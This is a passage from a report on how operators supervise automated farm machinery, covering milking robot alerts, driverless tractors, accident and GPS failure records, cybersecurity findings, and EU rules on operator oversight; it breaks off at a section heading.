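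Some farms build alerts into their routine. *Performance of a Sensor-Based Health Monitoring System* describes nine German dairy farms that had smaXtec sensors. Only one of the farms had a milking robot. Eight used the mastitis alerts to decide which cows to examine, and all nine had a second way to confirm the result, most often a simple milk test. The farms were taking part in a study of the sensors, so the farmers may have been keener than most to use the alerts. Even so, a quick test probably makes an alert easier to act on, because the farmer knows what to do on reaching the cow.

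Researchers could test how much the list itself matters by alternating two versions on the same farm. In some weeks the farmer would get the usual list, and in others a list of at most ten cows, each with a reason and a suggested check. The staff, herd and dealer would stay the same. A vet could count the missed cases by examining every cow that either version flagged.

### Night alarms and relief workers

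A farmer can read a milking robot's warning list in the morning, but the robot may have to wake someone if it stops milking at night. Karttunen, Rautiainen and Lunner-Kolstrup (2016), in *Occupational Health and Safety of Finnish Dairy Farmers Using Automatic Milking Systems*, surveyed 228 farmers who had previously milked by conventional methods. About a quarter of the farms they contacted gave usable answers.

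| Source of mental stress | Some | A lot |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms at night | 51% | 20% |
| Trusting relief or hired workers to manage the robot | 52% | 16% |
| Being on standby day and night | 42% | 10% |
| Alarms during waking hours | 26% | 1% |
| Trusting one's own skills with the robot | 16% | 1% |
| Working with the computer | 12% | 0.4% |

Night alarms were the most common source of stress, although 87% of the farmers had at most a few a month. Half of the farmers found being constantly on call stressful in itself, so part of the strain probably comes from knowing that the phone could ring. Reducing the number of alarms might therefore help less than expected.

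A night alarm could still be less of a burden if its message made clear whether the farmer had to act immediately. A farmer who reads "Robot stopped, cows cannot be milked" knows to get up, while one who reads "Cleaning fluid low, enough until noon" can go back to sleep. The survey covered how often alarms came at night but did not establish how many needed an immediate response.

After installing a milking robot, 48% of the farmers reported less mental stress and 32% reported more. Those who had installed their robot in the year of the survey were more likely to report a reduction (71%, compared with 46% of the others). The relief of no longer milking may wear off, or the newer robots may have been better. Karttunen and colleagues surveyed each farmer only once, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

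The table also shows that two thirds of owners were at least somewhat stressed about leaving the robot to relief or hired workers, but fewer than one in five doubted their own ability. Almost all the farms (95%) used a relief worker during the owner's annual holiday. Such a worker may know cows very well but be new to this particular robot, and has to manage it while the person who understands the settings is away. About a fifth of the farms had little or no written guidance for these workers.

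Karttunen and colleagues asked only owners, so the workers' view is missing. A useful screen for a relief worker would probably be much shorter than the owner's, listing only the cows to fetch, the cows to examine, what to do if the robot stops, and whom to call. It could also lock the settings so that a wrong tap doesn't change how the robot handles the herd for the rest of the year.

### A driverless tractor's working day

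Quint Pottinger, the Kentucky farmer who plants with a retrofitted tractor, has described his routine to several reporters. The tractor has Sabanto's driverless kit, while a separate system from Precision Planting monitors the planter behind it. Put together, the reports give this sequence:

1. Pottinger lays out the tractor's passes across the field in advance. The result is called a mission, and he can run the system from his phone, according to No-Till Farmer's *Autonomy Takes the Wheel*.
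2. In the morning he checks the cameras and starts the mission.
3. While the tractor works, the Sabanto system provides camera views. Precision Planting's Panorama software shows seed rate, planting depth and contact with the soil, and lets him change settings remotely. Alerts from both reach his iPad, as Miller (2026) reports in *Autonomy Comes to Kentucky Farm*.
4. After an alert he has three choices. He can fix the problem remotely, let planting continue if it is minor, or send the tractor to a set place, such as where the seed supply is parked, for someone to inspect.
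5. When the tractor finishes a field, he receives pictures from its front, rear and side cameras and has to confirm that the way to the next field is clear. Once it has crossed, he has to approve the start of planting. He demonstrates this in KET's *Driverless Tractor Helps Kentucky Farmer Boost Efficiency*.
6. If someone stops the tractor and drives it by hand, they have to return it to the spot where it stopped before it can resume, according to AgWeb's *Kentucky Farmer Saves Thousands of Dollars Letting a Robot Run the Planter*. It can't reverse by itself either, so people plant the corners.

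The crossing in step 5 is well designed. The operator gets one question when it matters, with the pictures needed to answer it, and the tractor waits. The operator doesn't need to know anything about software to see whether a truck is on the track. Because the question comes only between fields, the operator should also be less likely to answer "yes" out of habit than with dozens of obstacle alerts a day.

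Step 6 is more awkward, and Pottinger would like to be able to change the restart point. Until he can, a map marker labelled "Drive back to here to continue" would help an employee who did not see the tractor stop.

Having two monitoring systems matters because the tractor can follow its path perfectly while the planter puts seed at the wrong depth. An operator who looks only at the tractor's cameras could miss the problem, and Precision Planting did not design Panorama for driverless work. High Plains Journal reports that Sabanto's November 2026 update added support for the make of planter monitor that Pottinger uses. This may help connect the two systems.

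At first Pottinger looked at the planter every five minutes, but he soon left it alone for longer as he came to trust the text alerts. Before the spring season, he hoped to check it only every six hours. Sabanto recommends checking every four hours, while refuelling or refilling. At 3.5 miles an hour, his 20-foot planter covers about 8.5 acres an hour, so a fault that triggers no alert could affect 34 acres in four hours and 51 in six. How much he should trust the alerts depends on how many faults the monitors miss, and he can find that out only by digging up seed or waiting for the crop.

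He also learned to plan the tractor's stops. During his first autumn with it, he wasted time dealing with fuel, seed and maintenance as each need arose. He then began setting limits in acres so that the tractor would stop when several jobs were due at once. An interface could do this calculation for a beginner: "Seed lasts 40 more acres, fuel 55. Stop for both after 40?"

Under the plan Pottinger gave Miller, he and his employees share the supervision. In the morning, whichever employee comes in from that direction checks the planter, tops up the seed and refuels the tractor. Pottinger checks at noon, the nearest person checks in the evening, and Pottinger takes a last look from home at about eleven. If the seed won't last the night, he instructs the tractor to drive to the seed supply when the planter runs low.

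His employees therefore make many of the physical checks, while the alerts go to his iPad. Someone refuelling at seven in the morning needs to know if an alert came at five. A small display on the tractor showing the last alert and the last check would tell them, even if they never use the app.

### How far the Kentucky case goes

KET reports that the tractor planted 840 acres of corn in ten and a half days, and that Pottinger sold both of his large planters. But the articles all rely on Pottinger's own account of one farm, and none reports how often the tractor stopped, how many alerts were false or which faults went unnoticed. Their figures also differ. KET's work out at 80 acres a day, while No-Till Farmer gives an average of about 100, and the tractor's reported working day ranges from 12 to 20 hours.

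Pottinger is also far from a typical operator. He comes from an eighth-generation farming family, uses several digital systems at once and had staked much of the farm's future on making them work. According to No-Till Farmer, fewer than 50 US farms plant this way. His experience is good evidence that a skilled and motivated farmer can supervise a planter from a tablet, but it can't show how much of his success came from the screen and how much from knowing what a well-planted field looks like. His employees would be more informative to study, particularly on a day when he is away.

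There are enough machines for a larger study. AgWeb reports that Sabanto has 200 to 300 kits in use. Researchers could use Sabanto's records of alerts, responses and restarts to measure how long operators take to respond in their first and tenth weeks, and whether they press "continue" faster as the season goes on.

### Who judges the obstacle

When a driverless tractor stops for an obstacle, someone has to decide whether it may continue. Sabanto leaves this decision to the operator, while Carbon Robotics has its own staff make it. Vision Systems Design's *Carbon Robotics Launches Autonomous Tractor Kit* describes a remote centre where trained employees watch the tractors and deal with stops caused by obstacles such as a coyote or an irrigation pipe, leaving the farmer free to do other work.

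John Deere's system falls between the two, since staff at SparkAI, the firm Deere bought, help the software with unclear scenes. According to ASME's *Driverless Tractor for Hands-Off Farming*, the first version had six stereo cameras, and its software took about a tenth of a second to classify every point in the image and decide whether to continue or stop. The software also kept checking the tractor's position against a geofence, a virtual boundary around the field. The second version can detect things 24 metres away instead of 16, according to Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Unveils New Autonomous Machines*, and a phone app gives the operator live video, images and measurements.

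A tractor at 8 km/h moves about 22 centimetres in a tenth of a second. No person watching a phone could react that fast, so the emergency stop has to be automatic. A person still handles the restart, which is less urgent but can be just as dangerous if they mistake a child in the picture for a shadow.

Company staff in a control centre have an advantage in judging obstacles because they can practise every day, while a farmer with a reliable tractor may have to judge one only now and then, between other jobs. Staff can also take over when the operator is driving another machine, reads little English or is uneasy with the app.

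Remote staff, however, know less about the farm than a neighbour, who might recognise at once that the grey shape by the gate is the pump someone moved there yesterday. They also can't lift an irrigation pipe out of the way, so for many obstacles they still need to send a person, who has to be told where the tractor is, what is blocking it and whether it could start moving during the work. A picture with a pin on a map would show most of this without much text.

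The farmer also loses some control when remote staff can restart a tractor. Anyone standing near the tractor needs to know that it can be restarted remotely, and the farmer needs a stop command that the staff cannot override. The farmer's screen should also keep a record of each restart, with the picture and the name of the person who approved it. Without that record, the farmer never learns which corner of the field causes problems for the cameras, and may remain legally responsible for somebody else's decisions.

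Pottinger lays out the passes himself, whereas Mark describes Agco's PTx OutRun as a "digital driver" that plans and carries out a simple field task from a map with little human input. This should suit people who find planning software difficult. It also makes a preview more important, because an operator who has not drawn the route has no other way to know where the tractor will turn.

### A small tractor with three levels of control

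The driverless tractors in these reports mostly work on large fields, and their owners can pay for support. Sabanto's kit costs $70,000 without the tractor. *Facilitating Precision Farming Adoption in Smallholder Agriculture* (Soche, 2025) presents CropKit, a light micro-tractor designed for much smaller European farms. It works like a two-wheel tractor, which a person walks behind, and takes various attachments. Farmers can choose among three levels of autonomous control to suit the task. The design includes modules called Walk, Remote and Pilot, which very probably correspond to walking with the machine, steering it from a distance and letting it drive itself.

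CropKit's users choose a level of automation for each job, whereas users of the ARWAC weeding robot are meant to progress through its three settings. Someone could let CropKit drive itself along familiar beds in the morning and walk behind it on a wet slope that afternoon. People who dislike screens can use the machine from the first day by walking behind it, which also keeps them in practice for when the automation fails.

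The risk is that people may not know which level is active. A person who thinks the machine is waiting for a command may step in front of it when it is about to drive off. Each level therefore needs a signal that people can recognise from several metres away without reading, such as a coloured light on the machine. Switching to self-driving should also take a deliberate action.

Soche based the design on an online survey with 44 usable responses, eight interviews with farmers and other experts, a farm visit and a round-table discussion with farmers. The survey was in English, German and Dutch and circulated through personal networks and online communities such as Reddit, so it probably reached few farmers who avoid computers and hardly any seasonal workers who speak other languages. The project also included building and testing prototypes, but smallholders have not yet used the machine for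 a whole season. A farmer who never leaves the walking level during that season may distrust the automation, or may find that on half a hectare it saves too little time to be worth setting up.

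## Accidents, failures and cyberattacks

Makers of driverless tractors can count the hours their machines have worked safely, but hardly anyone records accidents. A California advisory committee looked for injuries involving autonomous tractors and found almost no hard data, in the state or abroad. According to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*, the main reason is that accident reporting systems don't separate these tractors from conventional ones. Most of what can be learned about operators therefore comes from related machines, such as spray drones, tractors with automatic steering and driverless mine trucks.

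### Who keeps the records

John Shutske, a farm safety specialist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told the committee that the historical data needed to estimate the risk of new machines "do not exist". In *Evidence of Safety in Autonomous and Highly-Automated Agricultural Machines*, he adds that the US system for classifying workplace injuries has only recently changed to cover farm robots. Milking robots are much older, but *Occupational Safety and Health with Technological Developments in Livestock Farms*, a review of research from 2015 to 2020, also found gaps in how researchers had assessed the hazards to workers.

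Precision Farming Dealer (2022) reports that California's safety standards board voted 4–3 to reject a petition from the manufacturer Monarch to allow tractors without a driver at the controls. Agri-Pulse's *Driverless tractors stoke fear mongering at Cal/OSHA* reports that Monarch also ran a trial under a special permit, and that board members and state officials complained it had not delivered enough data, even though the officials had set the data requirements themselves.

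Accident-free hours would not prove much either. If a maker reported 1,000 of them, its tractor could still average one accident every 333 hours, because a tractor with that rate has about a 5% chance of having no accidents in 1,000 hours (e^(−1,000/333) ≈ 0.05). At 12 hours of work a day, that rate means an accident roughly every four weeks, which no farm would accept.

Shutske would rather have records of what a machine encountered, how its safety functions performed and how many close calls it had. Also recording what was on the operator's screen at the time would help investigators tell an operator who got no warning from one who dismissed one.

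News headlines are a poor substitute for such records. The "driverless tractor" that killed a man in Kansas, described in SafetyNow's *Driverless Tractor Safety Fatality File*, was an Allis-Chalmers 190, an old conventional model with nobody at the wheel. A forum thread, *Remote-control tractor kills farm laborer*, quotes a news report about a death in New Zealand, but a remote-controlled tractor is not autonomous either.

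### Poles, cables and trees

Aviation authorities keep somewhat better records, which include spray drones. In July 2024 a drone struck an overhead power cable in Shropshire, England, and was substantially damaged. According to the official summary quoted in Aviation Safety Network's *Incident XAGP 100 Pro UAS Unregistered, Monday 29 July 2024*, the pilot had reprogrammed the drone after an error message about uploading the route, but missed a step.

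The pilot noticed the error message and acted on it, but made a mistake while correcting the problem, a step where a beginner is also likely to go wrong. A useful screen would have shown the new route on a map of known cables and prompted the pilot to check it before take-off. This would have helped only if the map included that cable.

Aviation Safety Network's *Accident DJI, Tuesday 10 December 2024* (2024) records in a single sentence that a drone hit a tree in Tasmania, and does not mention what the pilot could see. British summaries are fuller but rest wholly or largely on the pilot's own account. The AAIB (2024), Britain's air accident investigator, warns that it cannot assure the summaries' accuracy.

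Power companies hold the most useful records of accidents on the ground. In August 2017, a tractor on automatic steering hit a pylon near Grantham, England, and brought down a 132,000-volt line. The Irish Farmers Journal reports that the driver was watching the towed equipment and had not braked. FarmingUK's *Footage released showing potential dangers of auto-steer* (2018) describes the driver as well trained and experienced, so more training would probably not have prevented the crash. The pylon was in plain view, but the driver needed something to make them look up.

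Guidance software may have no record of a pole, so its screen can make a field look open when it isn't. In 2022, South Australia's electricity network recorded 13 collisions between farm machinery and its equipment in a few weeks, when it would normally expect three or four. It identified farmers' use of GPS as a clear problem (SA Power Networks' *Farm safety plea after high number of potentially deadly incidents* (2022)). ICT Career's *Tractor tech hitting infrastructure* explains that farmers had not entered the poles into the guidance system.

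These figures do not show how many of the collisions involved automatic steering, and neither does the count of 22 contacts in a year in north-west England from SP Electricity North West's *Urgent safety warning as farm machinery collides with overhead lines* (2026). Most farm accidents with electricity involve raised equipment such as spray booms, according to Western Power Distribution's *Farming safety*. Still, Manitoba Hydro's *Keep safety in sight this harvest season* (2026) links GPS and autosteer to a lack of focus, which fits the research on people who only watch a machine. A driverless tractor with obstacle detection might well have stopped for the Grantham pylon, so the crash is better evidence about inattentive operators than about such tractors.

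### A warning at the wrong moment

A warning can itself cause an accident. In February 2024 the pilot of a crewed spray plane in New South Wales began a spray run, and the spray system recorded no flow. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Air Tractor pilot's attention likely diverted by spray system warning* (2025) concludes that a warning on the cockpit display probably distracted the pilot just before the plane descended into the field. Its wheel touched the ground and the plane ran into an irrigation bank. The bureau never found out why the system had recorded no flow.

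A farmer who supervises a sprayer from the cab of another tractor is in a similar position. A blocked nozzle can wait until the end of the row, so a short tone and a message that stays on the screen would be enough. Alarms that require an immediate response should signal only dangers at least as urgent as steering.

People who work near a machine also need to know what it will do next. At an Australian mine, a control room operator directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection that existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. The truck and a water cart collided. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* notes that the cart's driver did not know the truck's assigned path. A better screen in the control room would not have given the driver that information. On a farm, a turn signal on the tractor would alert a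 fruit picker who has no app and cannot read English.

### Exactly on the wrong line

On 10 May 2024, a solar storm disrupted satellite positioning while many American farmers were planting. John Deere's *Older GPS Receivers Disrupted by Solar Storm* explains that charged particles interfered with the satellite signals, so machines could not determine their exact position. 404 Media's *Solar Storm Knocks Out Tractor GPS Systems During Peak Planting Season* reports that a chain of Deere dealerships warned that the accuracy of some systems was "extremely compromised". A Nebraska farmer described tractors standing idle at the ends of the fields.

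A tractor that stops is easy to notice. One that keeps going with a wrong position is harder, because the guidance screen depends on the same receiver as the steering:

displayed distance from the line = true distance from the line + receiver error

The automatic steering turns the wheels until the tractor's displayed distance from its line is zero. If the receiver's position reading is 30 centimetres too far left, the tractor settles 30 centimetres to the right of the line, while the screen shows it exactly on course.

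In corn planted in rows 76 centimetres apart, the gap to the neighbouring pass then becomes 46 or 106 centimetres, depending on which side that pass is on. An experienced farmer who looks back may spot the uneven gap. A beginner does not know what the gap should look like, and sees a tractor icon in the middle of a straight line. The saved map will also be wrong, because it records the row positions calculated by the receiver. This is one reason the dealers expected trouble at harvest, when machines return to those positions.

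Sudden changes in the error are easier to notice than slow drift. *Powerful solar storms are a nightmare for farmers* describes tractors lurching back and forth until the farmers steer by hand or stop. An operator outside the field would not feel the lurching, and a driverless tractor without a cab cannot be steered from on board. Slow drift does not make the tractor lurch, so even someone on board could miss it.

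*Solar activity knocks out GPS*, in Construction Equipment, reports that the dealers advised customers to turn off RTK, the correction signal for precise positioning. An operator who has never heard of RTK would not understand that advice. A more useful message would be "Position may be wrong. Stop planting. Measure the gap to the last row. It should be 76 cm." Anyone with a tape measure can follow these instructions without relying on satellites.

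A Deere service manager quoted in Space Weather Archive's *Solar Storms Are Driving Farmers Crazy* (2025) guesses that at least half of Midwestern farmers rely heavily on GPS all year. How much the GPS outage of May 10, 2024 cost farmers depended on the farm, its location and the timing, according to farmdoc daily's *How Will the GPS Outage on May 10 Affect US Farm Profitability?* (2024).

### What security researchers could reach

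Unlike a storm, which affects everyone in a region, an intruder can target a single machine. In 2021 a researcher known as Sick Codes began looking for weaknesses in John Deere's online services, starting with a free developer account. The researcher could identify customers' accounts. According to the security firm Kaspersky, one internal service also let anyone with access to it view information about any machine in its database, without checking whether they were authorized.

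The researcher Sick Codes also reached a system that gave control over some connected equipment, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The work included Case IH, another machinery brand. Deere and Case IH both fixed the weaknesses after Sick Codes reported them, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA helped in Deere's case.

In 2022 the same researcher took full control of two Deere display models. *6 Things Dealers Need to Know* (2022) points out that this required altering the circuit boards, so nobody could have done it remotely. This is a much smaller worry for a farmer than a weakness in an online account.

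The most serious finding for steering concerns the FJD AT2, a kit from the Chinese company FJDynamics that farmers add to an existing tractor. Felix Eberstaller and Bernhard Rader of Limes Security found that outsiders could track tractors around the world and interfere with the system, with more than 46,000 tractors affected, according to f0rw4rd's *Talks & Presentations*. Most such tractors still have someone in the cab, according to ThreatBeat's *Hackers Make Hay?*, and a driver can at least see the tractor go off course. The researchers' summary does not mention a fix by FJDynamics.

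John Deere's *Building Digital Security into Autonomous Tractors* lists a product security organisation founded in 2019 and added protection in hardware and software. Since July 2022, the company has also invited students to test its equipment for a week each year (John Deere (2023)). These measures are reasonable, but the company is reporting on itself, and a farmer has no simple way to check how well they work.

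### Locked tractors and warm freezers

Outsiders have already disabled farm machines remotely, in the best-known case to help the owner. In 2022, Russian troops reportedly took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million from a Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and moved them to Chechnya. The machines would not start because someone had locked them remotely. The German broadcaster DW repeats this account from CNN, whose story, carried by CTV News as *Russians plunder US$5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, relies on a Ukrainian businessman.

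If the same lock were applied by mistake, the rightful owner would think the machine had broken down. DW also mentions the worry that machines could be disabled for any reason. If the screen showed "Locked by the dealer at 9:40" and a phone number, the farmer would not spend the morning looking for a fault.

Criminals have so far concentrated on food companies. In ransomware attacks, they block a company's systems and demand payment. *State of the Threat* (2026), by Food and Ag-ISAC, an industry group that shares information about attacks, counts 227 ransomware incidents in food and agriculture from January through July 2026, up from 140 in the same months of 2025. The American victims in *Grocery Store Attacks Highlight a Growing Food Safety Concern* (2026), by the US government's audit office, GAO, were a meat company, a fruit company and a dairy brand.

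That article also describes an attack on physical equipment in October 2026, when hackers remotely raised the temperature of refrigerators and freezers at hundreds of European supermarkets, spoiling food and causing fires. On 5 November, US agencies urged businesses in food, farming and other sectors to secure their refrigeration controls, and gave advice on passwords and remote access (EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Warn Operators to Secure Industrial Refrigeration Controls* (2026)). *Industrial Refrigeration and Cold Chain Monitoring Systems Under Attack, FBI Warns* (Ohlemeier, 2026) reports that monitoring systems were also targets. In *After the freezer hacks* (Morrison, 2026), experts say farmers should take the attacks as a warning.

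GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) describes how an attacker could override a farm's automated systems, leaving crops with too much or too little water or the wrong fertiliser. This scenario is plausible but is not a reported case. The evidence on cyberattacks against autonomous field machines consists mainly of researchers' demonstrations.

In one attack described in the industry group's report, attackers display a fake error and persuade the user to "fix" it by running a harmful command. Operators with little digital skill may find it hard to tell this from a real fault. Makers could give them a rule, such as "We will never ask you to paste anything or enter a password to clear a fault", and design all their fault messages to follow it.

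### Three failures that look alike

If a sprayer's icon stops moving on the operator's phone, the cause could be a broken sensor, a lost connection or tampering, and each calls for a different response.

| | Broken sensor | Lost connection | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical sign on the phone | One reading freezes or jumps while others change | All readings stop at the same moment | Possibly none: false readings can look fresh and normal |
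| Best clue | A second sensor disagrees | Every reading is equally old | A command that nobody on the farm gave, or a screen that doesn't match the field |
| State of the machine | It may be working in the wrong place or at the wrong dose | It may be working normally | Unknown |
| Next step | Pause the job and check the sensor | Wait a set time, then go and look | Stop the machine physically and call the maker |

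The clues are not perfect, because a failed power supply can disable every sensor at once and an attacker can block a connection. Nleya and colleagues make a similar distinction, tracing perception failures to software, sensor hardware or communication. In California, the Cal/OSHA Standards Board's *Proposed Petition Decision* also lists sensor maintenance, keeping the machine in its field and preventing unauthorised interference as separate safety needs.

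When a machine appears to fail, a lost connection is usually the best first guess at the cause. FarmingUK names poor rural coverage among the main obstacles to driverless tractors. The fault can also be far from the farm. TechNadu quotes Sick Codes on an internet outage that took Deere's online service down for a few hours. The tractors recovered when they were back online.

If an app displayed "Possible attack" at every gap in coverage, almost all of those alerts would be false, for the same reason that most obstacle alerts can be false. The message should describe what the software has detected, such as "No contact with sprayer for 2 minutes."

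### A frozen map

At 14:10, an operator in the farm office sees an autonomous sprayer on screen in the middle of the field. The display looks normal, but the sprayer sent that position at 14:06. At 6 km/h it covers 100 metres a minute, so it may now be up to 400 metres away.

Showing the age of the last update, as in "Position 4 minutes old", makes it obvious when a map that looks current is out of date. The age has to be counted from when the machine took the reading, because old data will look new if the app counts from when it last refreshed the page. A faded icon inside a growing circle would give the same warning to someone who reads little English. The designer also has to choose how old a reading must be before the warning appears. Where coverage is as poor as at the worst Manitoba test site, a ten-second limit would trigger the warning so often that operators would soon learn to ignore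 it.

The operator next looks at the wheel speed. If that reading is also four minutes old, the connection has probably failed. If it is fresh and shows 6 km/h but the position isn't changing, either the satellite receiver is stuck or the wheels are spinning in mud. The software can make this comparison and show "Wheels turning, position not changing. Check the sprayer," so a beginner doesn't have to know which two readings should agree.

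The comparison is reliable only to the extent that the sensors are independent. Two readings from the same satellite receiver would agree even when both were wrong. An attacker who controls the whole system could also send a false position and wheel speed with a current timestamp. The operator then needs evidence from outside the system, such as a call to a worker who can see the sprayer.

The app's stop command travels over a connection that may have failed. Until the sprayer replies, the app should show "Stop sent, not confirmed", because a button that only turns red would lead the operator to believe the sprayer had stopped. A stop button on the sprayer works without the phone network, but the operator has to walk up to a moving machine to press it. A handheld stop with its own radio link is safer, and so is a sprayer that halts automatically after a set time without contact, although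 poor coverage might make it halt repeatedly.

The physical stop is especially useful for a low-skill operator because it works before anyone has found the cause of a problem. It should cut the drive and the spray directly, without relying on software that may be faulty or under someone else's control, and the machine should stay stopped until a person resets it on the spot. Commands also need to expire. Otherwise a "continue" pressed at 14:08 could reach the sprayer at 14:20, when somebody is standing in front of it to make a repair.

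### Viewing without controlling

All this is a reason to give more people more information, but security specialists could fairly object that every extra phone with access is another that attackers could steal or compromise. Rose and colleagues list weak cybersecurity among the concerns about farm robots, though they note that such concerns mostly come from research on other technology. In Robohub's *Robot farmers could improve jobs and help fight climate change* (2021), three of them write that the possibility of someone hacking a farm robot "cannot be overlooked".

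A farm can meet much of this objection by separating the right to view from the right to control. A possible division looks like this:

| Person | View | Stop | Restart | Change route or dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal worker nearby | Position and status | Yes | No | No |
| Relief worker | Everything needed for the job | Yes | After checking on the spot | No |
| Owner | Everything | Yes | Yes | Yes |
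| Dealer's technician | Fault data, for a limited time | Yes | No | Only with the owner's approval |

If a seasonal worker's phone can show where the sprayer is heading and stop it, but not steer it, a thief with the phone could delay the spraying for an afternoon but could not drive the machine off course. The simpler screen also suits someone new to the machine, since it has fewer buttons to press by mistake.

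The maker has to enforce the limits in the online service and on the machine. The 2021 findings suggest that hiding a button in the app is not enough, because the Deere service displayed machine data without checking who was entitled to it. The limits also fail if everyone on the farm shares the owner's password, as people are tempted to do when logging in is difficult. A card or short code for each worker would be easier to use and would show who gave each command.

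A live map of farm machines can lead a thief to an expensive tractor, and Morrison reports that thefts of GPS equipment are rising again. Seasonal workers need to see the machine in the next row, not where every tractor is parked at night, so the farm can limit their view to the current field and shift.

The owner's account remains the weak point because it can do everything. For the riskiest changes, such as adding a new phone with control rights or moving the field boundary, the machine could also require someone to press a button on it. This would prevent a remote intruder from making those changes alone, though the owner would occasionally have to walk to the machine.

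## What laws and standards require the operator to be shown

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) will require manufacturers that sell new autonomous field machines in Europe to give the operator certain information and controls. Making someone press a button on the machine before it accepts a risky change is so far only a design idea. The EU's AI Act and Data Act, two technical standards, British and Australian codes of practice and a Californian workplace rule are also relevant, but several of them are voluntary or don't apply yet.

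| Document | Whom it binds | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Manufacturers, importers and dealers | Applies from 20 January 2027; an older directive applies until then |
| EU AI Act, articles on transparency and human oversight | Providers and professional users of high-risk AI | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028, but not directly to machinery |
| EU Data Act | Companies that hold data from connected products | Has applied since September 2025 |
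| ISO 18497 and IEEE 7001 | Nobody, unless a law or contract refers to them | Published |
| British and Australian codes | Nobody directly | Published in 2023 and 2021 |
| California's rule on operators | Employers | In force |

### The supervisory function

The Machinery Regulation covers machines that can travel and work safely "without permanent interaction of an operator". It calls the person responsible a supervisor, and the link between the two a supervisory function. The definition of this function includes the words "remote non permanent surveillance", so the law already assumes that the supervisor will sometimes look away. Where the function is relevant, it has to meet these conditions:

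- The supervisor gets a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning in its working area.
- The machine alerts the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that need intervention.
- The supervisor can stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, and nothing else.
- These controls work only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working.
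- The machine cannot operate unless the function is active.

The word "impending" means that a row of gauges is not enough. The operator needs something close to Endsley's third level of awareness, which is foreseeing what comes next.

The last two conditions cause problems where mobile coverage is poor. Read literally, the fourth would disable the remote stop whenever the video failed, which is when an operator might want it. Other parts of the regulation require the emergency stop to work at all times and say that a lost connection must not create a hazard, so a sensible manufacturer would make the machine halt by itself when the connection drops. It is less clear whether a gap of a few seconds makes the function inactive. If it does, a sprayer on a farm with patchy coverage could stop and restart repeatedly for much of the day.

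### How clear the interface has to be

Other requirements apply to all machinery, including milking robots, which have no supervisory function of this kind because they stay in one place. The Machinery Regulation requires information that is easy to understand and does not overload the operator. Warnings on the machine should preferably use symbols, and manufacturers should avoid designs that need long periods of concentrated monitoring. They must also adapt the interface to the "foreseeable characteristics of the operators".

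That phrase is the most useful one for low-skill operators. A company that sells weeding robots to vegetable farms can easily foresee that some operators will be new to robots and that some will be wearing gloves. Two other provisions help less than they first appear to:

- Written and spoken warnings have to be in a language that users easily understand, but each member state determines which language that is. A Romanian worker on a German farm may therefore get German.
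- Instructions have to suit the reader's general education only when the machine is for non-professional operators. Farmers and their employees use machines for work, so this protection will usually miss them.

The regulation also requires a machine, where relevant, to communicate to operators, in a way they can understand, "what it is going to do and why". This goes further than most of the screens in the Manitoba experiments, which showed the machine's present state. However, the duty applies to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work at varying levels of autonomy. A manufacturer could argue that a camera system trained in the factory does not evolve because it no longer changes in the field, although its operator needs the explanation just as much.

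### Security, records and machines outside the rules

The Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks. The machine must collect evidence when somebody changes its software, and be able to show at any time which safety software is installed. A farmer who suspects tampering could at least tell the dealer what the machine shows.

The machine also has to keep data on the decisions of certain safety software for one year and a log of safety software versions for five years. These records are kept "exclusively" to show a national authority, on request, that the machine conforms. The regulation does not give farmers a right to see why a machine behaved as it did, such as why a sprayer failed to stop.

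The regulation leaves a large gap because it excludes agricultural tractors that come under the EU's separate tractor rules, though not the machinery mounted on them. It therefore covers a self-propelled weeding robot but may not cover a driverless tractor doing the same job. Spray drones mostly fall under aviation law. Machines placed on the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027 can also stay on sale, so a farmer who buys a robot from a dealer's stock that spring could get one without a supervisory function.

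### The AI Act's requirements arrive by another route

The AI Act sets stricter rules for high-risk AI, which includes some AI that keeps products safe. Article 13 requires clear instructions and enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output. Article 14 requires an interface that lets people oversee the system, understand its limits, override it and stop it safely. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

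These articles would suit farm robots well but will not apply to them directly, because in July 2026 the European Union moved the Machinery Regulation to a list of product laws to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to take effect by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own rules for high-risk AI in other products also begin. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the change should in principle spare manufacturers a second conformity assessment.

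Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that the change leaves workers' safeguards uncertain. They imagine a forklift that doesn't brake because its AI fails to recognise a person. The driver gets no explanation, and no record shows whether the fault lay with the sensors or the training data. The same could happen with a sprayer.

The concern about the two-year wait is only partly convincing. Under the new timetable, the high-risk rules for products would not have applied before August 2028, and the Machinery Regulation will cover some of the same issues from January 2027. The stronger objection is that the operator's protection now depends on rules the Commission has yet to write. Manufacturers may use the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but as Ståhl and Romani point out, standards cannot create protections that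 the law does not guarantee.

The amendments also narrow what counts as a safety component. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI intended solely for user assistance, automation or convenience has no safety function. Software that stops a sprayer when a child is in its way clearly has one. A chat assistant that tells the operator why the sprayer stopped looks more like user assistance, but if it wrongly reports that the path is clear, the operator may restart the machine. The new definition also includes components whose failure endangers people, so such an assistant might still count as a safety component, though its maker has a strong incentive to describe it as a convenience.

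The European Union's amended AI Act requires providers and professional users to support the AI literacy of their staff, taking account of each person's knowledge and training, but they need not guarantee any particular level. Oddly, on a literal reading, this duty covers a farm's chat assistant but not a high-risk obstacle detector built into machinery, because such detectors are exempt from most of the act.

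### A right to the data

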